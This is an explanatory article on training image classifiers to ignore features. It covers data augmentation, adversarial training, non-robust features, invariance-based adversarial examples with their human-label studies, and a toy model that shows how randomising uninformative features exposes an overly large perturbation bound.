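# Teaching classifiers which features to ignore: data augmentation, invariance and adversarial robustness

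## What does it mean to train a classifier to ignore a feature?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most research on the subject uses images, which a classifier receives as lists of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks, has images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels, so each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier uses these numbers and a large set of adjustable parameters to compute a score for every class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Training means adjusting the parameters on labelled examples until the answers match the labels. The loss measures the mismatch, and is small when the correct label gets a high score and large when it does not.

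A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if the picture is slightly darker or the cat is two pixels further to the left. People ignore such changes easily, but a classifier has to learn to ignore them during training. It can fail by reacting to changes that do not matter or by missing changes that do. One remedy is to specify during training what the classifier should ignore.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a number. In this sense, an image's features include how furry it looks, how many bright pixels it has, and the strength of a pattern spread across the whole image that is too faint for a person to notice. Roughly, a classifier ignores a feature if its answer stays the same when only that feature changes.

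Digital images usually store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose someone can change each number in the cat photograph by up to 8, which is 8/255 of the full range. A value of 120 could then become anything from 112 to 128, and a person would still see the same cat. The list of changes is called a perturbation, written δ. A norm measures the perturbation's size. The one used here, the max norm or ℓ∞ norm, is the size of the largest single change. The limit of 8/255 is the perturbation bound, written ε.

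Such small changes can overturn a classifier's answer because they add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain this with a plain weighted sum of the inputs. If every one of n inputs moves by ε in whichever direction its weight favours, the sum moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 that comes to about 96 times the average weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel: with weights of equal size, the typical shift is under twice the average weight. An input altered so that the model's answer changes although the true label does not is a sensitivity-based adversarial example. (Most papers just say "adversarial example", but a different sort will matter later.)

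### From an average to a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss L as small as possible over examples x with labels y, drawn from a data distribution D:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average. The formula does not directly constrain the classifier's outputs at inputs that are near x but never appear in the data.

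Data augmentation adds such inputs. It trains on altered copies of the examples, usually with their labels kept. If t is an alteration drawn at random from some collection T, such as small shifts and left-right flips, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta,t(x),y)\big]$$

Somebody has to choose T, and the choice carries a claim about the task, namely that none of these alterations changes the right answer.

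Adversarial training keeps the label and alters the input too, but it replaces the inner average with a maximum over a set S of allowed perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big], \qquad S=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this formula the centre of the field. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure starts from a random point within the bound and works out which direction raises the loss for each pixel value. It moves every value a fixed step that way, pulls back any value that has left the bound, and repeats. On CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of size 2 within a bound of 8. Training then updates the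 parameters as usual, using the perturbed image in place of the original. By Danskin's theorem, this update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily.

As the formulas show, adversarial training can be seen as data augmentation in which the copies are chosen to maximize the current model's loss. This interpretation goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained on an equal mix of clean and perturbed digits and updated the perturbed ones as the model changed. They compared the method to hard example mining among noisy inputs and noted that the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the average loss over random noise of the same size.

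They also trained networks on random noise as a control. On MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25 of the brightness range, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of adversarially perturbed digits. Adversarial training reduced that to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of up to the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, so training on noise gave almost no protection. The 17.9% needs some caution because the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on one-step examples with a large ε can have no resistance to a multi-step attack. The comparison with noise still holds, because the noise-trained networks failed even against the weaker one-step attack.

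Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, wrote that adversarial training was already popularly viewed as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation. Surveys still classify it as data augmentation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, put adversarial examples under "data enhancement", alongside techniques such as blanking out random patches of an image. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) includes "adversarial augmentation" in its catalogue of techniques.

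One objection to treating adversarial training as augmentation, raised in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), is that augmentation methods do not depend on the model. A left-right flip is the same for every network, while an adversarial copy is computed for particular parameters and becomes outdated when they change. This seems right, and it makes training slower, since with an attack of k steps each training step takes about k+1 times as much computation. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted another difference, which is that augmentation normally uses changes one expects to meet at test time, whereas adversarial inputs rarely occur naturally. The formulas are still alike, but these differences are a reason not to assume that whatever holds for flips and shifts also holds for worst-case noise. *Probabilistically Robust Learning*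 by Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) takes an intermediate approach, requiring robustness to most perturbations in the set instead of all of them.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that still get their original label under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the bound, so a stronger attack can only lower it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack at 8/255, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

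Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. Both numbers have improved since. *Auto-ART* (2026) draws on ten models from a public leaderboard for the same dataset and bound, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. The gap in clean accuracy has narrowed but not closed. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same architecture and finds that, where a direct match exists at this bound, the robust models' clean accuracy is 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower.

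This loss of clean accuracy is called the accuracy-robustness trade-off. It is surprising on the augmentation view, because well-chosen extra copies should also help on ordinary test images. Tsipras and colleagues found that the copies do help when training examples are scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but that the benefit shrinks and then becomes a loss as the training set grows. They also proved, for a simple artificial task, that the loss can be unavoidable.

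The other trade-off, the sensitivity-invariance trade-off, is less familiar. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, report that training a model to resist sensitivity-based examples can make it worse on invariance-based ones, where a change to the input alters the true label but not the model's answer. Robust accuracy cannot detect this because it counts the original label as correct for every perturbation within the bound, even those that change the true label.

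### Training on images with the wrong labels

Why do ordinary classifiers react to perturbations that people cannot see? Ilyas and colleagues argue that the reaction is, by the standards of ordinary training, reasonable. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation, that is, if the average of

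$$\min_{\delta\in S}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

is still above zero. A non-robust feature predicts the label in the data, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature and has no preference for the robust ones.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" shows that real datasets contain useful non-robust features by training a classifier on images that look mislabelled. The experiment assigned each CIFAR-10 image a random new class, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier predicted that class, and used the new class as the label. A picture that still plainly showed a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures reached 63.3% accuracy on the normal test set, which has unmodified images and correct labels. Guessing gives 10%, and training on the original data gives 95.3%. The features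 the classifier learned from dogs labelled "cat" therefore helped it recognise real cats.

The perturbations may have added a little of the new class's visible appearance to the images. Ilyas and colleagues cite a calculation by Gabriel Goh that such leakage accounts for a small part of the accuracy. Their second version of the experiment is harder to explain by leakage, because each new label followed from the old one by a fixed rule, so that all dogs might become "cats" and all cats "ships". A classifier that relied on visible shape would learn that dog shapes mean "cat" and do terribly on the normal test, but the trained classifier scored 43.7% on it.

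They also tried the reverse, starting from images picked without regard to the label and adjusting each one until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as some labelled training image. The features this network used then matched that image's label, while the others came from the unrelated starting image and so, at least approximately, did not predict the label. Ordinary training on these adjusted images, with no adversary, produced a classifier with substantial robust accuracy, because ordinary training does little to make a classifier use features that don't predict the label in the training data.

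*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the mislabelling design to medical images and also reports useful non-robust features. How much these features explain is less settled. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", perturbations that fool a model without touching any predictive feature of the data, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether non-robust features should be called useful. They tested the features in self-supervised learning, where a model learns from images without labels, for instance by filling in masked parts, and found them of little use. They conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that happen to work in one style of training.

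### Uninformative in the dataset, uninformative for the task

Calling a feature "uninformative" is ambiguous, as Li and colleagues' complaint shows. A feature is uninformative in a dataset if knowing it does not help predict that dataset's labels, and uninformative for the task if the true label does not depend on it. The true label is whatever an oracle would assign, and in practice the oracle is the agreed judgement of human labellers.

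Tramèr and colleagues give a good example of a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but has little to do with what the label means. The number of bright pixels in an image should have very little to do with whether the digit is an 8, since the thickness of the pen changes the count but not the digit. In MNIST, though, the count predicts the class 8 fairly well. The images are centred, straightened and nearly black-and-white, which removes so much natural variation that an incidental property can track the label. Similarly, a highway in the background predicts the label "car" if most photographs of cars in the dataset have one. Non-robust features are probably another example, since they predict the labels in CIFAR-10, but reversing them wouldn't change the label any human would give the picture.

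A feature can also be uninformative in the data but still matter for the task. In a collection of upright digits, rotation is uninformative because it never varies. But a 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so a digit classifier should not ignore rotation altogether, even though someone who looked only at the data might conclude that it should.

From here on, "uninformative" on its own means uninformative for the task. No statistic computed from the dataset can establish that a feature is uninformative in this sense, so the knowledge has to come from a person who understands the task. The usual test cannot confirm it either, because test images normally come from the same source as the training images and share their accidental correlations. A classifier that rightly ignores the bright-pixel count therefore gives up a clue that would have raised its accuracy on the MNIST test set.

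## Can a classifier be too robust?

A classifier that labels every image "3" is perfectly robust in one sense: no perturbation can change its answer, so it has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples. But it will still answer "3" when someone redraws a 3 as a 5. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this extreme case to argue that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness leaves out how a classifier responds to changes that do matter. The constant classifier is easy to detect because its accuracy is very low, but it is harder to detect a classifier that has high clean and robust accuracy and still ignores changes that would make most people give a different label.

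### Classifiers that ignore too much

The idea first appeared a year earlier, in work that did not involve robust training. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built classifiers from invertible networks, which turn an image into an equally long list of numbers and can also run backwards, from the list to the image. The classifier uses only a few of the numbers, one score per class, and discards the rest. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the scores from one image with the discarded numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they could replace the visible object without changing any of the scores. An approximate version of the attack also worked on a non-invertible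 network.

They attribute much of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which a network can minimise by using just enough evidence to predict the label and ignoring the rest. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, at a position that gave away the class, and left it out of the test digits. A standard network made no errors on the training digits but misclassified 73.8% of the test digits, although these were as legible as before. An invertible network had an error rate of 57.1%, and an extra loss term that penalises class information in the discarded numbers cut this to 34.7%.

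Tramèr and colleagues later gave formal definitions of both kinds of adversarial example. Let h(x) be the classifier's answer and 𝒪(x) the oracle's label, which can also be ⊥ ("none of the classes") for an image that people cannot label. Take an input x that the classifier gets right. An input x* is an ε-bounded sensitivity-based adversarial example if

$$h(x^*)\neq h(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon,$$

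and an ε-bounded invariance-based adversarial example if

$$h(x^*)=h(x),\quad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\neq\mathcal{O}(x),\quad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\neq\bot \quad\text{and}\quad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon.$$

The first definition omits the oracle and assumes that no change within ε alters the true label. If this assumption holds, there are no invariance-based examples within the bound.

The 2018 paper had no bound in its definition. Tramèr and colleagues added one because they look only at the classifier's final answer, which makes the attack trivial without a bound. Given an image of an 8, any unmodified digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would count as a successful attack. Jacobsen and colleagues had themselves pointed out that without a bound the two kinds of example can be the same input. A 5 that the classifier takes for a 3 is sensitivity-based when compared with a correctly classified 5,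 and invariance-based when compared with a correctly classified 3.

The two attacks still find different errors. In their 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues show this with an artificial task in which a classifier must tell whether a point lies on an inner or an outer sphere in 500 dimensions. Their classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates, and it still gets nearly every test point right. The invariance attack moves a point from the inner sphere along the ten ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, without changing the classifier's answer. The sensitivity attack moves a point along the outer sphere, shifting its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier places it on the inner one. The invariance attack works only from the inner sphere and the sensitivity attack only from the outer, so a tester who tried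 just one would miss the errors the other finds.

### Why no single bound prevents both failures

Call a distance aligned with the oracle if inputs with the same label are always closer together than inputs with different labels. That is, for every x, every x₁ with the same label as x and every x₂ with a different label,

$$\text{dist}(x,x_1)<\text{dist}(x,x_2).$$

The usual norms do not come close to this. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a goldfinch photograph. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch clearly recognisable.

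Suppose x has the label y. The size of the smallest change that gives it a different proper label is

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}.$$

Let x₂ be the input this change produces, such as the pineapple picture. If the distance is misaligned at x, there is some x₁ that is at least as far from x as x₂ is and still has the label y, such as the goldfinch under heavier noise. Now suppose training makes the classifier give the same answer everywhere within a distance ε of x.

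If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the protected region does not reach x₁, and the classifier may misclassify x₁, which would be a sensitivity-based failure. If ε is at least ε*(x), the region contains x₂, and the classifier gives x₂ the label of x, which is an invariance-based failure.

The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. A classifier with one answer for the whole region must be wrong about x₂, but it may still get x₁ right for other reasons. A classifier that matched the oracle everywhere would make neither mistake. So the argument shows that one number cannot specify what a classifier should ignore, not that every classifier has to fail. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so the number would also have to differ between images.

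Tramèr and colleagues prove in Lemma 4 of their paper that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, we can build a perfect classifier by picking one example of each class and giving each new input the label of its nearest example. Because the distance is aligned, the nearest example is always from the input's own class, so the label is correct. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise.

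Full alignment requires any two cats, in any pose and lighting, to be closer together than any cat and any dog. A distance whose small neighbourhoods contain no label changes is much easier to find, and it is enough if the goal is only to resist small perturbations. The lemma rules out the more ambitious plan of writing down a simple distance and expecting robustness training to produce all the right invariances from it.

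### Digits that people relabelled

On MNIST, a classifier can easily become robust to changes that should affect its answer. Because the images are nearly black-and-white, the classifier can first round every pixel to black or white. This removes most changes smaller than half the brightness range, but it can also delete a grey stroke that a person can see. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) show pairs of images, such as a 1 and a 4, that look quite different but become identical after rounding.

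Tramèr and colleagues tested whether robust classifiers make this kind of mistake. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which classifiers had become robust to large perturbations. Human labels are expensive, so they wanted to test every model on the same set of images, and their algorithm for making invariance-based examples therefore does not use a classifier.

The ℓ0 version of the attack limits how many pixels change, but not by how much. Given an 8, the algorithm searches the training images of other digits for the one that differs in the fewest pixels. It may first rotate each candidate by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, shear it by up to 20% or resize it by up to 50%. If the best match is a 3, the algorithm finds the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, groups them into clusters, and applies various subsets of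 the clusters to the 8. A generative model then scores how plausible each result is as a 3. Successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

The ℓ∞ version is simpler. It picks a suitable target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original is a 1, and moves every pixel's brightness towards the target's by up to 0.3 or 0.4 of the full range. One of the researchers also made 50 examples by hand in an image editor that enforced this limit.

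Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. The reported success rate was 55% for the ℓ0 attack. For the ℓ∞ attack, it was 21% at a bound of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. The handmade images reached 26% and 88% at the same bounds. The gap at 0.4 suggests that the automated attack finds only some of the label changes that the bound allows.

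The 55% figure is probably too high under the 70% rule. Tramèr and colleagues also report that, of the 100 images, people kept the original label on 34 and reached no consensus on 18, which would bring the total to 107. The text of the study's 2019 version gives 48, 34 and 18, which add up to 100, but its table still gives 55%. For the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3, the 2019 text gives 14 successes and the table 21%. The tables probably count every image whose most common label was a new one, a looser criterion that Tramèr and colleagues used when they chose images for testing the models.

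The next table shows how often six classifiers agreed with people on the relabelled images, alongside their ordinary robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct. The ℓ0-sparse model is a defence against changes to a few pixels. ABS compares an image with a generative model of each digit, and Binary-ABS does the same after rounding the pixels. The last two models used adversarial training with PGD, one with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 and the other with an ℓ2 bound of 2.

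| Classifier | Robust accuracy, ℓ0 (25 pixels) | Agreement with people, ℓ0 examples | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ (0.4) | Agreement with people, ℓ∞ examples (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 51% |
| ℓ0-sparse | 45% | 38% | 0% | 27%† |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 60% | 8% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 0% | 18% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 0% | 56%† | 7% | 16%† |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 40% | 27%† | 0% | 19%† |

A dagger marks the entries that Tramèr and colleagues star and do not count as attacks, where the images lie outside the defence's bound. The ℓ∞ model was trained against changes of up to 0.3, so changes of 0.4 are outside its bound. A typical ℓ0 example changes 25 pixels by more than half the brightness range each, which comes to more than 2.5 in the ℓ2 norm and exceeds the ℓ2 model's bound of 2. The model still disagrees with people on these images, but the defence was not meant to cover them. Without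 the daggered entries, agreement on the ℓ0 examples is 38% to 58% for the robust models, compared with 80% for the undefended one.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the undefended network. The 2019 version has the same ℓ0 figures for all five robust models, but its undefended baseline agreed with people on only 54% of the images, slightly less than ABS and the ℓ∞ model. On the ℓ∞ examples at 0.3, that baseline agreed with people on none, so there was no gap, while the 2020 baseline, a ResNet-18, agreed with them on 33%. Some of the difference between robust and undefended models may therefore come from the architecture. The sample at 0.3 is also small, with only 21 images counted as relabelled, so the 33% for the undefended model is seven images and the 14% for ABS is three.

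A second experiment avoids the problem of the baseline by varying only the bound. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of one architecture with ℓ∞ bounds from 0 to 0.4 and found that the networks agreed less with people as the bound rose. Even models with bounds below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Training at 0.2 gave a robust accuracy of only 6% against perturbations of 0.3, but it still made the network worse on invariance-based examples of 0.3 and above. So training caused unwanted invariance beyond its bound while giving little protection there. I think this is the study's best evidence for the trade-off, though it rests on the same few images.

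### A guarantee about the original label

Measured robust accuracy normally depends on how strong the attack is. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for particular images, no perturbation within the bound changes the model's answer. Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified MNIST model that is proven to have at least 87% accuracy on the test set at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.4.

The model gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automated examples at this bound. People had relabelled many of these images, so the model agreed with them on only 63% according to the main text (60% in the introduction). The 63% is consistent with people having relabelled 37 of the 100. On the 50 handmade examples, the model agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

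The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model gives the original label throughout the region, including where that label is wrong. If an image is among the certified 87%, any change within 0.4 that alters its true label is an invariance-based adversarial example, so an attacker does not need access to the model. The model can still do well on the normal test set because MNIST has overly robust features, which predict its labels and survive changes this large.

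*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that a digit classifier can be relatively robust to both kinds of example when it is trained on both at once, and finds that training on one kind after the other works less well. The images need human labels because the labels from the earlier generation algorithm were not reliable. Human labels provide information about the oracle that a norm does not contain.

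### Smaller bounds and natural photographs

A bound of 0.4 is very large for MNIST, because an attacker can paint a grey stroke on the black background and dim a white stroke to 0.6 of full brightness. The standard bound for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, which may be too small to change the true label of any photograph.

That hope seems slightly too optimistic. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a CIFAR-10 model with 74% robust accuracy and showed people the images that had fooled it. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so people would also score only about 90% when judged against those labels. Curves they fitted to the results of models of different sizes also level off near 90%. The human study was small, so the 10% is a rough estimate.

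Some informal evidence also comes from a lecture audience. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes showing the audience an image of a house that an attack had altered until a model classified it as "road", and an image of a sea altered until the model classified it as "mountain". The audience agreed with the model when choosing from a short list of classes.

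These images suggest that 8/255 is larger than ε*(x) for some photographs, although they are not invariance-based examples for the attacked models, which changed their answers just as the people did. Robust accuracy then counts a model's agreement with people as an error, so a model with 100% robust accuracy would have to be wrong about these images. Larger bounds make this worse. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and note that some defences aim for robustness at 32/255.

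It is less clear whether robust classifiers trained on photographs ignore more of what people see. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large perturbations that don't change a model's answer, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps against them.

One experiment points partly in the opposite direction to the MNIST results. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image while roughly preserving the response of one output unit, such as the unit for "cup". They asked 25 people to sort the images into 12 categories. People recognised the images found using an adversarially trained network more often than those found using a standard one, so the robust network's invariances were closer to human ones. The advantage shrank when the search maximised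 the difference in the network's deeper layers instead of in the pixels.

This does not directly contradict the MNIST study. Tausani and colleagues' images lie far outside any normal perturbation bound, and their search preserves the response of a single unit, not necessarily the classifier's final answer. Tramèr and colleagues had already discussed a similar finding, that in robust networks it is hard to find two images with different true labels and nearly the same class scores. They regard this as a separate question from whether the final answer stays the same when the perturbation is within a bound.

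Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared people with robust ImageNet classifiers more directly in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 images on which two of four robust models confidently gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The models matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched it 85.0% to 86.8%.

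The models' average here has to be 50%, because the two models disagree on every image and exactly one of them matches any given person. The average is therefore weaker evidence against the models than it looks. The more informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in generating the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is real, but we can't tell from this study how much of it comes from robustness training, because the study did not test undefended models or limit the images to small changes from an original.

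## How would randomising over uninformative features help?

An MNIST classifier can be provably robust and still misclassify a digit that someone has altered, because the dataset contains clues that survive the alteration. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model in which one feature determines the true label and the others only correlate with it. The model also suggests a remedy. If we know that a feature is uninformative, we can redraw its value at random for every training example, regardless of the label, so that using it no longer helps the classifier.

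### One feature that fixes the label

Every input in the task is a list of d + 2 numbers. To generate one, draw a hidden sign z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and then set

$$x_1=\frac{z}{2},\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}+z & \text{with probability } \tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1k\right)\\ -z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad x_3,\dots,x_{d+2}\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt d},\,k\right).$$

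The last part means each remaining feature comes from a bell curve with average z/√d and variance k. The oracle uses only the first feature, so the true label is sign(x₁). Since x₁ is always +½ or −½, it has to change by just over ½ to alter the true label.

The second feature is twice as large as the first, so reversing it takes a change of more than 1. Each feature from x₃ onwards is almost useless on its own. With d = 10,000, its average is +0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, and the noise is at least a hundred times larger. Together these features can still be useful, because the noise partly cancels when we add them up.

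The larger k is, the less the features other than x₁ reveal about z. In the real world, k is large. At k = 100, x₂ matches z 50.5% of the time, and the sum of 10,000 weak features has the right sign only 54% of the time. But people who assemble datasets tend to choose clear examples and centre them. Tramèr and colleagues call this "sanitising", and in their model it lowers k to 1 + α for some small α. At α = 0.1, x₂ matches z 95.5% of the time and the sum of the weak features has the right sign 83% of the time, but the oracle still uses only x₁.

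The bright-pixel count, which predicts the digit 8 in MNIST, corresponds to x₂. Small changes to nearly black or nearly white pixels also leave the count about the same. A classifier that relied on it could still output "8" after someone turned the digit into a 3 by changing only a few pixels.

### A fragile classifier and an overly robust one

With a small probability δ, noise makes the recorded label in the dataset the opposite of sign(x₁). Tramèr and colleagues then state two lemmas about what a classifier can learn from the sanitised data.

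The Bayes-optimal classifier has the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach on the data. According to Lemma 6, it is accurate on unmodified inputs, but an attacker who can change each feature by an amount of order 1/√d can almost always make it disagree with the oracle. The necessary change shrinks as the number of weak features grows. These failures are sensitivity-based adversarial examples, since the true label stays the same.

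Lemma 7 shows that a classifier can keep an accuracy of roughly 1 − α/2 on the dataset even if an attacker can change every feature by as much as 0.99, yet still be excessively invariant. The classifier is sign(x₂). Changing x₁ by just over 0.5 alters the true label but not sign(x₂), so the attacker can turn every input that this classifier gets right into an invariance-based adversarial example.

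### Where the noise falls

Lemma 6 does not seem to hold for the model as printed. Neither this objection nor the repair below comes from the paper.

In the printed model, x₁ determines z. The other features are noisy copies of z, so they add no information about it once we know x₁. They cannot help predict the noisy labels either, because the labels are flipped at random after the features are generated from z. For every possible input, then, the label equals sign(x₁) with probability 1 − δ. The Bayes-optimal classifier is therefore sign(x₁), which is robust to any perturbation smaller than 0.5.

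A network trained on this data could still be fragile. Ilyas and colleagues show a two-feature example in which minimising a standard loss produces a fragile classifier even though a perfectly robust and accurate one exists. But Lemma 6 concerns the best possible classifier, so it requires a dataset in which the weak features improve accuracy.

Moving the noise from the label to x₁ appears to be enough. We first draw the label y, then generate x₂ and the weak features from y as we previously generated them from z. We set x₁ to y/2 with probability 1 − δ and to −y/2 with probability δ. Tsipras and colleagues place the noise the same way in the earlier model that inspired this one. If the oracle is still sign(x₁), the dataset's label differs from the oracle's in a fraction δ of cases, just as before, but the other features now follow the recorded label. For example, most readers might take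 a digit for a 9 when its writer meant a 4, while its pen strokes share incidental features with other 4s in the dataset.

In the repaired model the weak features can sometimes reveal that x₁ is misleading. Since each feature is independent evidence about y, the Bayes-optimal classifier adds up their log-odds (the logarithm of how much more probable the observed value is under one label than under the other):

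$$F(x)=\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,\text{sign}(x_1)+\log\frac{2+\alpha}{\alpha}\,\text{sign}(x_2)+\frac{2}{(1+\alpha)\sqrt d}\sum_{i=3}^{d+2}x_i$$

It outputs +1 if F is positive and −1 otherwise. Its accuracy is at least 1 − δ, because sign(x₁) alone achieves that. If an attacker moves every weak feature by ε against the label, the last term changes by 2ε√d/(1 + α), which grows with d, while the first two terms stay the same size. A perturbation of order 1/√d is therefore enough to reverse the output (Lemma 6).

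The classifier is fragile only if x₁ is sometimes misleading, because with δ = 0 the weight on x₁ is infinite. But the weight grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks, so even one misleading x₁ in a million leaves the classifier fragile when d is large.

Lemma 7 needs less repair. The feature x₂ is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.99 cannot reverse its sign. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, sign(x₂) matches 95.5% of the labels in the repaired model and 94.5% in the printed one, where the random flips reduce the match rate.

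### The repaired model in numbers

With α = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and d = 10,000, the formula for F gives x₁ a weight of 4.6 and x₂ a weight of 3.0, and the weak features together contribute 1.8 on average in favour of the correct label. For a typical input, all three contributions favour the correct label and add up to about 9.5.

This classifier is about 99.4% accurate, compared with 99.0% for sign(x₁) alone. The other features correct an error by sign(x₁) on 0.53% of inputs and introduce one on 0.17%, so they add less than half a percentage point of accuracy, but they make the classifier fragile. A perturbation of 0.01 per feature lowers the total by 1.8, and one of 0.052 cancels it. The classifier's robust accuracy is about 96% at a bound of 0.02, 54% at 0.05 and practically zero at 0.1, although the true label would not change until the perturbation reached 0.5.

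Adversarial training would try to find a better classifier for each bound. The next table gives the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could reach on the sanitised data, before and after x₂ and all the weak features are redrawn at random. As usual, robust accuracy counts the original label as correct for every perturbation.

| Perturbation bound | Sanitised data | After randomising |
|---|---|---|
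| 0 | 99.4%, using all features | 99.0%, using x₁ |
| 0.01 to just under 0.5 | 99.0%, using x₁ | 99.0%, using x₁ |
| 0.5 to just under 1 | 95.5%, using x₂ | 50% |
| 1 or more | 50% | 50% |

The steps in the table occur where the attacker becomes able to erase more features. At 0.01, which is 1/√d, the attacker can move the average of every weak feature to zero, so those features no longer give evidence of the class. At 0.5, the attacker can set x₁ to zero for every input, regardless of class. On the sanitised data, x₂ remains until 1, where the attacker can erase it too.

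Suppose a developer trains on the sanitised data with a bound of 0.6, which is too large. The best robust classifier now uses x₂ instead of x₁, so it ignores the only feature that determines the true label. The developer would see only that robust accuracy is 95.5%, compared with 99.0% at a smaller bound. A drop of that size looks like the normal effect of a larger bound, and clean accuracy has fallen by the same modest amount.

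After randomising, no classifier can do better than chance at a perturbation bound of 0.6. This is the right outcome, because an attacker who can change x₁ by that much can change the true label. Randomising stops sign(x₂) from appearing robust and makes it obvious that the bound is too large. It lowers accuracy on the sanitised test set by 0.4 percentage points.

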